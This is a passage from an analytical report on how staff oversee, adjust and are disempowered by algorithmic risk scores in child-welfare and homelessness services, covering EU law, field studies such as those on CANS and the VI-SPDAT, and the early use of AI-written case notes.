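Ben Green doubts that overrides are much of a safeguard, even when the rules look good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and add their own biases. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

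Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee that particular tool as promised. The public and its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Allegheny staff caught many scores that were wrongly low, and the later Colorado trial suggests that workers with a score may protect children better than workers without one. But staff in both places had information that the model lacked, which supports Green's demand that agencies test oversight in their own settings. A good result in Allegheny doesn't show that a hurried assessor on the phone in Queensland would do equally well.

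Green is not defending the Australian ban. If people are poor at correcting an algorithm, the algorithm has to be good enough without them, and the agency should first prove that it is. Taylor Fry's review did not try to prove this, and the Ombudsman's investigation did not test it.

### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation could try to escape this restriction by having a person sign decisions without really making them, a problem European law has had to deal with.

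The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A person who had been refused a loan brought a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the company that could explain it would not be responsible for a decision.

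The case was about credit, and the court did not say how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a public agency whose staff almost always follow a score. Override rates would then become legal evidence. An agency whose clerks depart from the tool six times in a thousand would struggle to argue that the clerks were making the decisions. Allegheny County, where staff often departed from the tool, would have a stronger argument.

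A score that is found to be the decision can still be legal, because a national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards for the people affected. A European country could therefore adopt something like the Australian tool, but it would have to defend its safeguards, and a delegate's signature would not be enough.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human must be able to do. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services count as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These rules cover much of what the Polish clerks lacked, but the Act sets no minimum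 time for considering a case and does not give individual caseworkers the right to make the final decision.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that decide on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will not apply to some tools, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably not cover a questionnaire like the VI-SPDAT, whose designers chose the points by hand. The Australian tool would be harder to classify, because people wrote its first two layers into law but a regression produced the third.

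## Staff disempowerment: control, skill and accountability

Scores can disempower staff in four ways. Staff may lose the power to decide, like the Australian home-care assessors who cannot change a funding level. They may lose their say in what goes into the record and what the agency does with it. Their skills may fade or never develop because a score does part of the work that used to exercise them. They may also be blamed for results they did not control. Blame is not itself a loss of control, but it makes the other losses more serious, because a worker who has to answer for a decision needs the means to make it well.

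A right to override scores leaves staff with the power to decide, but it doesn't protect them from other kinds of disempowerment. Elena, a hypothetical call screener, may set aside any score, but nobody asked her which facts about a family the software should count, and she can't find out which ones it does. After six years with the tool, she looks at the score first and reads the family's history less carefully than she used to. One day she screens out a report with a low score, the child is badly hurt, and an inquiry asks why she didn't override it.

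Some losses of staff power are justified. If a tool stops a prejudiced worker from turning away clients they dislike, the clients are better off.

### Collecting data for funders

Staff often lose control over what they record before anyone calculates a score, because a service's funders can decide what staff must write down. *Disempowered by Data* (Bopp, Harmon and Voida, 2017) describes how this happens in non-profit organisations and social enterprises. *Data Cultures Part II* (2024), an AMT Lab article about arts organisations, sets out the three stages of what it calls Bopp, Harmon and Voida's "cycle of disempowerment".

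The organisation first loses autonomy, because it has to collect the figures that grant reports require, whether or not they help it run its services. The second stage is data drift, in which nearly all its data collection shifts away from its own mission and towards satisfying funders. In the last stage, fragmentation, staff build separate home-made databases that don't match, because several funders want different figures. Maintaining these databases takes time that staff could have spent on their own questions, which presumably makes the organisation even more dependent on its funders' measures.

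Suppose a shelter believes that its guests do best once they are back in touch with their families. One funder asks how many nights guests stayed, and another asks how many moved into housing. After a few years the shelter can report both figures precisely but doesn't know how many guests have contacted their families. Anyone who later builds a score from its records will have to leave family contact out.

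Funders have a fair claim to some of this information. A government that pays for housing should know whether people stay housed, and a shelter that chooses its own measures might choose flattering ones.

Cheng, Kim and Sullivan (2026), in *Collaboration by Mandate*, looked for similar effects in central Florida, where 47 agencies share the homelessness database that the federal government requires. They interviewed six people who manage or use it. Small providers mostly entered data to meet the requirements and relied on ready-made reports. Larger ones had more influence over what everyone collected, and they had staff who could analyse it. One provider explained that a low acceptance rate looks like failure, but if the programme has also used all its funding, the same rate is an argument for more money. An agency with nobody to make that argument may look as if it is failing.

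Central control also had practical benefits, because providers who tried to add their own data to the system often created duplicate records and missing values. Four of the six interviewees worked for the agency that runs the database, so the study offers limited evidence of how frontline workers see it. The study also concerns power between organisations, and a caseworker at a large, influential provider may have no more say over the form than one at a small provider.

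### One assessment with three uses

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives a much closer view of workers who had to use an algorithm. Over two years, Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that provides child-welfare services for the state, and interviewed 20 of its staff. The state required the agency to use an assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), which has 104 items in eight areas. A caseworker fills it in with information from the foster parents within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

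The designers of CANS meant it to help people talk about a child. A team would first work out what the child needed, then use the form to record its conclusions and share them with others. The state turned it into an algorithm that produces three results, and each created different pressures on the people filling in the form:

| Result | What a higher level of need brings | Pressure on the answers |
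|---|---|---|
| Mental-health services | More services for the child | To be accurate, so that the child gets the right help |
| Foster-care level, from 1 to 5 | A home with more highly trained carers | Downwards, when specialised places are full |
| Foster parents' pay | More money | Upwards, to keep a foster home or satisfy its owners |

Suppose Luis, a nine-year-old who has violent outbursts, is placed in a foster home. His foster mother drives him to therapy every week, enrols him in football and sits up with him at night. Six months later the outbursts have nearly stopped. An honest assessment would now lower her pay, although she is doing as much work as before. If she can't afford to continue, Luis will have to move, which may undo his progress. His caseworker can prevent the pay cut by recording more outbursts than he now has, but the algorithm may then recommend therapy he no longer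 needs.

Staff repeatedly described versions of this problem. One supervisor said that exceptional foster parents could get half the rate of others who put in no effort. Some foster parents treated the payment for a previous child as their standard rate and pressed caseworkers to match it. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre with no free places, staff changed the answers until it recommended a foster home or group home, even if that home was poorly equipped for the child.

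CANS also left out context that staff thought important. It covers behaviour over the past 30 days, but one child became severely ill every year around the winter holidays, when a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff raised the scores in advance because the form had no place for a crisis they knew was coming. A clinical therapist pointed out that children's behaviour often gets worse when they begin to deal with trauma in therapy. Someone who reads only the scores could conclude that the therapy is failing.

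### Repair work

Saxena and Guha describe these edits as repair work, the extra effort of getting a process to work again after a tool has disrupted it. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," the agency's programme director said. She saw the repair work as an ordinary part of carrying out policy, which always has gaps that staff must fill.

Repair work gave caseworkers back some of the power to decide, but only if they hid what they were doing. Experienced staff taught newer colleagues how to get a higher payment without attracting attention. Many of the edits helped a child stay in a good home. Others, which are harder to describe as repair, gave in to foster parents who, according to staff, ran foster care like a business.

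The edits also made the records less useful. Policymakers had expected payments to fall as good care reduced children's needs, but the agency's data specialists described several cases where payments kept rising. A predictive model trained on these records would learn from needs that staff invented to keep a placement going. The agency also couldn't easily check its own practice, because it had to enter its data in a state system and couldn't download them for analysis.

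Giving caseworkers full control over the form would not necessarily make it accurate. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which therapists were more likely than caseworkers to find mental-health needs. Therapists have medical training, but they are also paid for the services that follow, whereas caseworkers have to arrange appointments for the needs they find. Both groups therefore had incentives, unrelated to the algorithm, that could bias their assessments.

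The study is good evidence of how one score can create conflicting demands on staff. It is weaker evidence of how common the edits were, because nobody counted them. Saxena also chose mainly experienced staff, and only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the people who visit families.

### What Allegheny told its screeners

Staff could see every item in CANS, and they used that knowledge to change the result. Allegheny County, by contrast, published documents about its hotline model online but deliberately told screeners little about it, because the designers and managers feared that screeners would manipulate the entries.

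For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. These were apparently the same people who took part in Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues' study of racial gaps. The tool was about five years old by then. Staff remembered basic training in how to run it and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them which facts it used or how much each counted. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

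So the staff investigated it themselves. They bet on what a family's score would be, then ran the tool to see who was right. Some calculated a score with and without a particular relative and compared the two. They learned a fair amount this way, but not all of it was correct:

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | Mostly true |
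| More people in a report means a higher score | True for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
| Public benefits raise the score | The model had not used benefit records since November 2018 |
| The current allegation makes little or no difference (some staff) | The broad type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

These mistakes can affect families. For example, a screener might discount a score of 19 because they wrongly believe the family's benefits produced it. One supervisor also saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information, and experiences like this made some staff regard the tool as unreliable.

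The CANS edits show that the county's fear of manipulation was reasonable. But caseworkers enter the CANS answers themselves, while Allegheny's model takes most of its information from existing records, which screeners can't alter much without making their own reports less accurate. Secrecy also didn't stop screeners from using the discretion they had. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if they thought it would unfairly raise the score. The county probably gained little protection from keeping its staff uninformed, and it lost some of their trust.

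The county in the later Colorado trial told its workers more about the model. According to *Better Together?*, they knew what information it used and what it predicted, and their training used examples to teach them not to decide on the score alone. They still got no explanation of why a particular family's score was high. The tool seems to have helped children in that trial, but nobody tested how much the training contributed.

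### Pressure over overrides

Allegheny's staff were allowed to depart from the score, but some felt they shouldn't do it too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff thought they had crossed an unspoken one in some months. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that "someone's watching". Some staff said they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement.

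One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers saw the same screener prepare to screen out a report, see a high score and switch to screening it in. The screener said, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the level at which the county's default applied.

The designers had intended the written reason for an override partly to collect feedback on the model. Staff found writing it tedious and often heard nothing back. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback. Staff therefore had less say over the tool, although each of them could still override it in a particular case.

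The pressure on staff had limits, at least in the tool's early days, when they screened out about a third of the reports with the mandatory label. The county has good reason to track overrides, but the monthly meetings might have felt less like surveillance if the analysts had also looked for cases where the staff were right and the model was wrong, and told them about those cases.

### Whether skill fades

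Skill loss can mean that experienced workers get worse at assessing families or that new workers never learn to do it well. The evidence for either in social work is limited.

The closest evidence of fading skill in Allegheny is what staff said about themselves. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they discussed the tool's behaviour with coworkers less than they used to, and thought they were now less likely to disagree with it. This could be an early sign, but they might also have learned when the score tends to be right. They attributed these changes to getting used to the tool and giving up on feedback, and staff who have stopped arguing may still recognise a wrong score.

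The risk to new staff seems greater. Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. In Wisconsin, most case managers quit within two years, roughly the time Saxena and Guha say it takes to learn the work. With turnover that high, few staff stay long enough to lose skills they already have. But high turnover would leave the agency short of skill even if it had never used a score, so comparing newer and longer-serving staff can't show the tool's effect.

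Two studies from 2026 suggest that dependence on the score is not inevitable. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied still practised the whole assessment, because they saw the score only after making a first decision. In Haim and Vaithianathan's study, the score's small effects faded, but they should have lasted or grown if staff had come to depend on it. However, Haim and Vaithianathan's study has serious weaknesses, and neither study measured skill.

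### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term for a person who had only limited control over a largely automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of one crucial water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the control room and had put off repairs to a pipe that had been clogging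 for weeks.

A screener who sees only a score, without the reasons for it, is in a somewhat similar position. But a screener can usually open the family's records and phone the caller again, so they have far more control than the operators had. If a caller describes a child in immediate danger and the screener ignores this because the score is low, the screener deserves some of the blame. The concept fits the Australian delegates better, since they sign funding decisions they cannot change.

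Elish's cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, so they can't show how often this happens in social services. Saxena and Guha say that agencies expect caseworkers to take responsibility when automated decisions turn out badly, but they don't describe a particular case. Kawakami and colleagues report a minor one, in which an Allegheny supervisor sometimes screened in high-scoring families under pressure from superiors, against their own judgement. The caseworkers who had to investigate these families then complained to the supervisor, who couldn't easily explain the decision because caseworkers don't see the score.

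### Staff who value scores

Many staff want a score for at least some decisions. All four Allegheny supervisors and four of the nine screeners used it when they were unsure. One screener found it helpful for reports of a dirty house, where they worried that their own values might affect the decision. Another had sometimes been surprised by supervisors' decisions before the tool arrived and thought that decisions had since become a little more consistent. These workers used the score to check their own judgement and lost little or no power by doing so.

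For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies and found similar support. Staff valued the tool as a source of extra information and accountability, but complained of technical faults, poor explanations and scores that didn't fit the report or the law. The researchers checked their findings in focus groups that included the tool's developers and evaluators, which may have made some staff less frank.

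Supervisors were especially positive in that study, perhaps because a score lets them question a caseworker's decision and so can shift power from caseworkers to them. The accountability that supervisors praise may feel to screeners like being watched.

The Wisconsin staff who disliked CANS objected mainly to how the state had used the answers. They were not against scoring either, and appreciated another tool, 7ei, which their own agency had developed. Teams used 7ei to discuss and score a family's progress in seven areas linked to trauma, and it did not predict an outcome or set anyone's pay.

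A score can also make a decision easier to defend. If a child comes to harm, a screener who followed the tool can point to the score, while one who overrode it has to justify their own judgement. Saxena and Guha warn that any such tool can become a "safe default" for overworked staff. In Allegheny, though, some staff feared being accused of not using the tool. Following the score protected them from a risk that the tool had created, and some families got an investigation that the screener or supervisor thought unnecessary.

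## The unrecorded work of making scores usable

Wisconsin caseworkers spent hours repairing foster-care assessments, and this work never appeared in any record. It is a form of invisible labour, meaning work that a data system depends on but that nobody records, counts or pays for as such. Ordinary paperwork does leave a record. When a case manager writes up a meeting, the agency can count the note, and often needs it to get paid for the meeting. But the agency has no count of the visits it took before the client agreed to meet.

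The words "as such" matter in this definition. An outreach worker earns the same salary whether she spends the afternoon typing or talking to a man in a tent, and her agency may even log the conversation as outreach. But nobody counts that afternoon as part of the time it took to produce the man's vulnerability score, so a manager who asks how long a VI-SPDAT takes will be told seven minutes.

In homelessness services, this work includes gaining enough trust to ask intrusive questions, fitting the details of a person's life into data fields, correcting wrong or outdated records, keeping private records, and reassessing clients whose scores seem wrong.

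### Winning trust

For *A feeling for the data*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 people involved in homelessness services in Austin, Texas, which used the VI-SPDAT assessment to decide whom to help first. One city employee's client had nothing in the shared database because she had never taken the assessment. The employee had to "scrape and peel for months" before being able to help her, and thought it would have gone faster if someone had explained to her what the assessment was for.

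Without that trust, the sickest people can get the lowest scores. Another interviewee worked with people who were "literally dying on the street" but scored very low, because the assessment relied on what they said about themselves. Some were too ill to recognise they had a problem, and others were too suspicious to tell a stranger about it.

Managers from 28 American homelessness systems described similar problems in interviews in spring 2022. One said workers were supposed to complete the VI-SPDAT within a week of meeting someone. A woman who has exchanged sex for money will probably answer no when a case manager she barely knows asks about it, and the manager thought this particularly affected Black women. Workers can wait until the client knows them better, but she may then lose her place to someone who answered sooner.

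### Three kinds of intake in Toronto

Moon and colleagues watched this work as well as asking about it. Over three months they interviewed 31 staff at eight service providers in Toronto and observed 21 staff for about 60 hours. Toronto doesn't rank people with the VI-SPDAT, but its staff collect much of the same information, and the amount depends on where a person first asks for help:

| | Call centre | Street outreach | Shelters |
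|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find a free bed that suits the caller | Support people living outdoors and prepare their housing papers | Give people a bed and help them apply for housing |
| Intake questions | Name, date of birth, race, gender, accessibility needs | Similar, plus physical and mental health | Similar, plus work, drug use, allergies and the reason for homelessness |
| Past services that staff can see | Most of those in the city | Only their own organisation's | Only their own organisation's |

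The limits in the last row protect clients' privacy. One shelter worker said they give people "a fresh start", since staff who could read a difficult client's file might refuse to take that client. But because of the limits, workers also have to ask for the same facts again. The call centre repeats its main questions if someone rings back more than 24 hours later, because a couple may have split up or a caller may have developed trouble walking. Callers rarely get a bed the first time, so many answer the same questions repeatedly.

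People who are tired of the questions may stop answering them seriously. A shelter worker recalled a white man, already angry about the service, who said he was Black when asked his race. Toronto trains staff to record what clients say about themselves, so the database can list one person under several races or genders. This respects the client, but analysts then have no obvious way to choose between the answers.

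Staff also have to decide when to stop asking. Moon and colleagues describe a client who came to a shelter straight from hospital. He was weak and had trouble with the stairs, but told the worker he had never had any medical problems. The worker recorded none so that the client could lie down, and expected a housing worker to raise the subject after getting to know him better. This was considerate, but the database would have the wrong information about his health until someone asked again.

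Other facts went missing for practical reasons. Two of the six shelters the researchers visited held intakes in semi-private rooms. Elsewhere, staff asked about health and drug use in places such as a dining hall or an area near the entrance, and at one shelter the worker sat in an office and telephoned the client in the lobby. At two shelters, staff wrote the answers on paper and typed them up later, while other residents interrupted to ask for medication or to do laundry. Some paper forms lacked questions that had since been added to the database.

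The researchers watched six shelter intakes, and each of the six workers did the intake differently. When workers noticed they had forgotten a question, some went back to the client, while others recorded that the client had not answered. In the database, that entry looks the same as a client's refusal.

### Why records go stale

Staff at a Toronto shelter keep updating the intake form for two reasons. A client's circumstances can change within days, such as when the client finds a job, loses a partner or hurts a leg. Clients may also share more over time, which makes the record more accurate even if nothing in their lives has changed. A worker there explained that someone who won't name any next of kin on the first night may name a friend a few months later.

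These updates create a problem for anyone who builds a predictive model from the database. Suppose a client reports no mental illness in January and schizophrenia in June. The illness may have begun in the spring, or the client may have had it for 20 years and only trusted someone enough to disclose it in June. A model that treats the change as a new illness will misread the second case. Checking the case notes might help, but a worker may not have written down why the answer changed.

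Moon and colleagues saw some of these errors happen, which makes their evidence stronger than interviews alone. But they watched only a few intakes in one city, and supervisors chose some of the participants. The researchers also did not interview any clients, who might have given different reasons for inconsistent answers.

Combining databases creates further work. Slota and colleagues describe an attempt in the Austin area to link homelessness records with court, arrest and health records, so that the city could estimate how much public money supportive housing saved. Staff negotiated a large data-sharing agreement and matched some records, but they could not find a way to keep matching them at scale and never produced the estimate. However, the contacts they made helped fund one of the area's largest supportive housing projects in some time, a benefit that a count of matched records would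 not have shown.

### A feeling for the data

Slota and colleagues say that people who use such data need "a feeling for the data", meaning a close understanding of its origins, strengths and limits. The phrase adapts "a feeling for the organism", which the historian Evelyn Fox Keller used to describe the geneticist Barbara McClintock's patient attention to her subject.

One example concerns a man with a developmental disability who had been in and out of prison. When a worker asked whether he had access to food, he said yes. The staff had seen him eating out of a dumpster. His "yes" was true as he understood the question, but anyone who read only the form would have thought he was eating properly.

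A worker who gets an answer like this can record the yes, explain the question and ask it again, or enter no because they know how he eats. Asking again seems best, since the man can then correct his own answer, but it takes longer and gives the worker a chance to lead him towards the answer the worker wants.

Slota and colleagues found that experienced assessors sometimes stepped in to make a client's recorded risk more accurate, which the researchers call "benevolent negotiation". Their study is good evidence that workers know things that aren't recorded on the form, but weaker evidence of how often they act on that knowledge, because 19 of the 31 interviewees were managers, directors or coordinators. The researchers also asked each person for one satisfying and one frustrating case, which probably brought out more striking stories than a random sample of cases would have.

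### Private records

Staff put some of what they know into records that the rest of the system can't access. One Toronto shelter, run by a partner organisation, used the city's database but kept the more detailed information in its own software.

Privacy can be a good reason for this. Data Justice for Youth's *More Than Just a Name* (2024), a booklet from a research lab at Trent University in Ontario, quotes the manager of a supportive housing programme who does not enter clients' data in the shared homelessness database. Her organisation has legal duties to protect health information, and she thought too many workers could look up people who were not in their care. The Trent team spent two years talking to people in Ontario's homelessness and child-welfare organisations, according to The Conversation's *Technology is far from a silver bullet for solving homelessness*.

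Private records protect clients, but they can also make a ranking less fair. If a programme keeps a client's psychiatric history only in its own files, the client may look healthier in the shared database than they are. Staff then have to supply the missing facts in conversation. A municipal manager told the Trent researchers that her team holds case conferences, meetings where staff from different services discuss a client, partly because someone may have been through three programmes without anyone documenting it. These meetings help only if someone who knows the client attends.

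### One client, from first contact to score

Walter, Nadia and the times in the table are invented. Walter is 58 and lives in a tent. Nadia is an outreach worker in a town that uses version 2.0 of the VI-SPDAT to rank people for housing.

| What Nadia does | Minutes | What she enters in the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Visits Walter eight times before he will give his surname | 160 | Nothing |
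| Phones two shelters and finds that an old record under a misspelt name is his | 45 | A corrected name |
| Explains why she is about to ask about drugs, violence and illness | 30 | Nothing |
| Does the survey | 7 | A score of 6 |
| Writes in her own notebook that he limps and seemed to hide something about his health | 5 | Nothing |
| Looks for him after the police clear the camp | 120 | A new location |
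| Takes him to a clinic, where he admits that he stopped taking his insulin and avoids doctors | 180 | Nothing |
| Does the survey again | 7 | A score of 8 |

Nadia spends 14 minutes on the two surveys and nine hours on everything else. The database records the corrected name and new location, but not how long she took to find them. Her employer may record the clinic trip as health support, which it was, but the trip also raised Walter's score from 6 to 8, with one point for avoiding medical help and one for the medication. This moved him from the band for rapid re-housing to the band for permanent supportive housing.

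After the first survey, Nadia was fairly sure that Walter was ill, so she could have changed two answers to yes in a couple of minutes and gone home. The database would have contained the same answers and the same score of 8. A manager who looked only at the scores could not tell whether a worker had found out the answers, guessed them, or made them up.

### When the worker's view comes first

Under coordinated entry, workers are supposed to collect facts, calculate a score, and then use it to choose a service. *Street-Level Realities of Data Practices in Homeless Services Provision* (Karusala, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a study of how a large American county allocated housing, found that this order was sometimes reversed. In those cases, according to Moon and colleagues' summary, the caseworker first formed a view of how vulnerable a client was, and this view then became data. If the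 score didn't match this view, the worker might reassess the client to justify the service they had in mind.

As a result, a score of 8 might mean that a client has eight recorded problems, or that an experienced worker thinks the client needs supportive housing and knows that an 8 is required to get it. The second kind of 8 could even be the better guide to need, since the questionnaire predicts so poorly. But people who read the score can't tell which kind it is. The study relied on interviews, so it shows that workers score clients this way but not how often.

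Government workers elsewhere also adjust data to get a result. In *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, Liu and boyd (2026) drew on fieldwork in a Chinese local agency and at the US Census Bureau. They found that officials routinely cared more about the effects data would have than about what it represented. Data that looked fake could help an institution function, but it could also serve the officials' own interests. In homelessness services, a worker might raise a score out of concern for a client, or to help their programme meet its target for the number of people housed.

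Workers can also have a reason to lower a score. An Ontario manager told the Trent researchers that young people need a high score for intensive case management, but a high score rules them out of her transitional housing, and many need both. In one of the 28 American systems, rapid re-housing programmes preferred clients who scored between 6 and 10 and avoided those at 12 or above. There was too little permanent supportive housing for the highest scorers, so a high score could keep someone on the street, which would have given workers a reason to make very sick clients look healthier.

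### Who loses when a score goes up

The case for adjusting answers is strongest when the worker knows the recorded answer is false. If the man who eats from a dumpster loses an apartment because he said he had access to food, following the procedure has helped nobody. It would be hard to tell a worker who has probably seen him every week for years to leave the answer alone, especially since the survey is poor anyway.

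The difficulty is that somebody else wanted the apartment. Suppose a town has two apartments and four clients, with these scores:

| Client | Original score | One worker adds 3 | All workers add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | **10** | **13** |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | **12** |
| Cal | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Dee | 7 | **10** | 10 |

People whose scores are in bold get an apartment. When only Dee's worker adjusts a score, Ben no longer gets an apartment, and he will probably never find out why. If Dee really is sicker than Ben, the town has made a better decision. But the decision depends on both scores, and Dee's worker has never met Ben, who may have hidden just as much as she did.

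If all four workers add three points, the order doesn't change, and Ana and Ben get the apartments. Adjustments therefore distort a ranking mainly when some workers make them and others don't. But even when everyone makes them, the cut-offs become less useful. All four clients now score at least 8 and fall in the same band, so the form no longer separates those who need permanent supportive housing from those who don't.

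Clients with experienced or forceful workers are likely to gain the most. Ontario communities now keep a "by-name list" of people who are homeless, which a city can use to draw up a priority list for housing. A municipal data administrator told the Trent researchers that about five years earlier, the worker who made the most phone calls about a vacancy often got it for their client. The list was supposed to help people equally, whether they had "10 cheerleaders" or none.

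A programme manager in the same booklet explained how workers could get round this. If she wanted to house someone quickly, she said, "I know what number I have to put them at." A worker who once phoned a landlord on a client's behalf can now adjust the client's score instead. Unlike a landlord who got five phone calls, the people who use that score may not know that anyone was lobbying.

Data Justice for Youth argues that room for workers' judgement can be a resource, because it lets them respond to needs that the form misses, and distinguishes this from discrimination. The distinction is fair, but a kind and unprejudiced worker who helps Dee can still deprive Ben of his apartment. The booklet's better examples show judgement used openly, such as a panel that reads each applicant's score and then discusses the person's whole situation and the units available.

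### What a model learns from adjusted answers

An adjusted answer stays in the database after the apartment has been assigned. Suppose a developer later uses that database to build a model that predicts who will become homeless again. The database correctly lists 100 people as having a chronic illness, and 40 of them become homeless again. Workers have also ticked "chronic illness" for 50 healthy people because they were worried about them for reasons the form didn't cover.

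If the workers were right to worry and those people got no extra help, perhaps 30 of the 50 return. The database then has 70 returns among 150 people marked as ill, or 47 percent, and the model will overestimate the risk from chronic illness. If the false answers got them supportive housing, perhaps only five return. The rate is then 45 in 150, or 30 percent, and the model will underestimate the risk and may give people who really are ill too low a score.

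The developer can't fix this by subtracting a standard amount, because the error could go in either direction. More data won't help either if workers keep adjusting the same answers. Moon and colleagues warn that developers tend to forget the many decisions staff made when creating the records. They also found that frontline staff were often unaware of how their entries affected later analysis. A worker who changes an answer to help Dee probably isn't thinking about a model someone might build with it years later.

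### Open corrections and workarounds

Some American communities correct scores without changing the client's answers. In one of the 28 systems, mental-health providers can bring case notes that support a different score, for instance if they know that a client who denied any illness has schizophrenia. Another system has a worksheet for "medical decliners", which adds a point for people with a history of refusing medical care. Both methods let a reader see why the score went up. The worksheet also applies to everyone with that history, so the extra point doesn't depend on having a persuasive worker.

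Another system responded by removing agencies that had skewed their clients' scores. This protects people like Ben from dishonest assessments, but doesn't help a client who is too ill to describe their illness. An agency that punishes adjustments without offering an open way to correct a score may get more records that match what clients said but are inaccurate.

These managers all came from communities in one national campaign to reduce homelessness, so they may have heard more about the tool's faults than managers elsewhere. Some still defended the VI-SPDAT as a reasonable place to start.

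Staff can also work around the list without changing the score. A transitional housing worker in Ontario told the Trent researchers that she kept getting the same young people from the by-name list. One had turned down housing six times, and others would not move in without a partner. She also knew young people in the shelter whose names never came up. She and her manager began taking applications from them too, and explained to the city why they had not filled the room from the list.

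This was more open than changing a score, but it created more work. To "appease the city", the worker first arranged interviews with people on the list who she knew would not come, and usually rescheduled once or twice. The room stayed empty in the meantime. The city's own reports could show that a client had missed an interview, but not that the city's procedure had led to an appointment nobody expected the client to keep. Canadian researchers have since studied workarounds in child welfare and homelessness organisations for *Workarounds to Mandated Data Practices* (2026), using observation and focus groups with 25 people.

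### Counting the hours

Researchers have seldom measured how much time this work takes. Slota and colleagues report that getting one client assessed took months, but do not say how many hours the worker spent on her case. Moon and colleagues watched staff for about 60 hours but did not publish a breakdown of how the staff used their time. Batya Kemper, in the account published by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, says the "data bureaucracy" took up much of her time, but she does not measure it.

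Even a good time study would need to separate the work that the score causes from the work that good care requires anyway. Nadia would have visited Walter's tent and taken him to a clinic even if the town had no questionnaire. But she would not have done the survey twice, and might not have spent half an hour preparing him for it. Researchers who attributed all nine hours to the score would greatly overstate the work it causes, while those who counted only the 14 minutes of surveys would miss the half-hour of preparation and perhaps the search for his old record.

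A record that spares Walter from telling his story to five agencies may save more time than it takes to keep, but the staff who keep it may not be the ones who benefit. One Ontario manager said she collected data because she had to, and that it did nothing for the homeless young people she served except keep her funding going. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that unequal resources and authority often pushed some participants into compliance-focused roles.

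Counting invisible labour could also add to the burden on staff. If an agency logged every conversation, its outreach workers would have another form to fill in, and a manager might ask why one worker needed eight visits when a colleague needed three. The colleague's clients may have been easier to talk to. An agency could avoid most of this by asking a sample of staff to keep anonymous time diaries for two weeks a year. They would record time spent on repeated questions, corrections and reassessments, but not chats over coffee.

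## AI-written notes and case summaries

Software can now do much of the writing that takes up social workers' time. It uses language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to generate new text. Some tools turn a recorded visit into a case note or a draft assessment, and others condense a long case file into a paragraph.

AI-written notes and summaries can also lose facts about a client, and the loss is harder to notice than with a score. Anyone who sees that Marcus scored 7 on the VI-SPDAT knows that a number can't describe his life. But a summary saying that he "has some health problems and receives disability benefit" reads like a description, so a reader has no reason to suspect that it leaves out heart failure and psychosis. Social workers also leave things out of their own notes, but they at least have the chance to decide what to omit.

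British councils have adopted AI transcription quickly. Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same tool in 2025. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, a research summary from the profession's regulator, Social Work England, reports that 40 percent of 155 social workers said they had used AI at their employer's direction. In answer to another question, 24 percent said they had used generative AI without such direction.

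### From conversation to filed record

Newcastle City Council describes the usual process in its public record of Magic Notes, a tool made by Beam. The tool produces a draft transcript and summary of a recorded conversation. Staff review and edit these, then copy them into the council's case system, and a fact can be lost at each step.

Suppose Ruth, a social worker, visits nine-year-old Jamie and his mother. Jamie goes quiet whenever anyone mentions his stepfather. Ruth sees this, but the recording contains only a few pauses. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a Scottish webinar from February 2026, the researcher Oliver Bruff says AI transcription tools also struggled in hospitals and in large families where people shouted over each other. Some children were uncomfortable with the device because they had bad memories of recorded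 police interviews.

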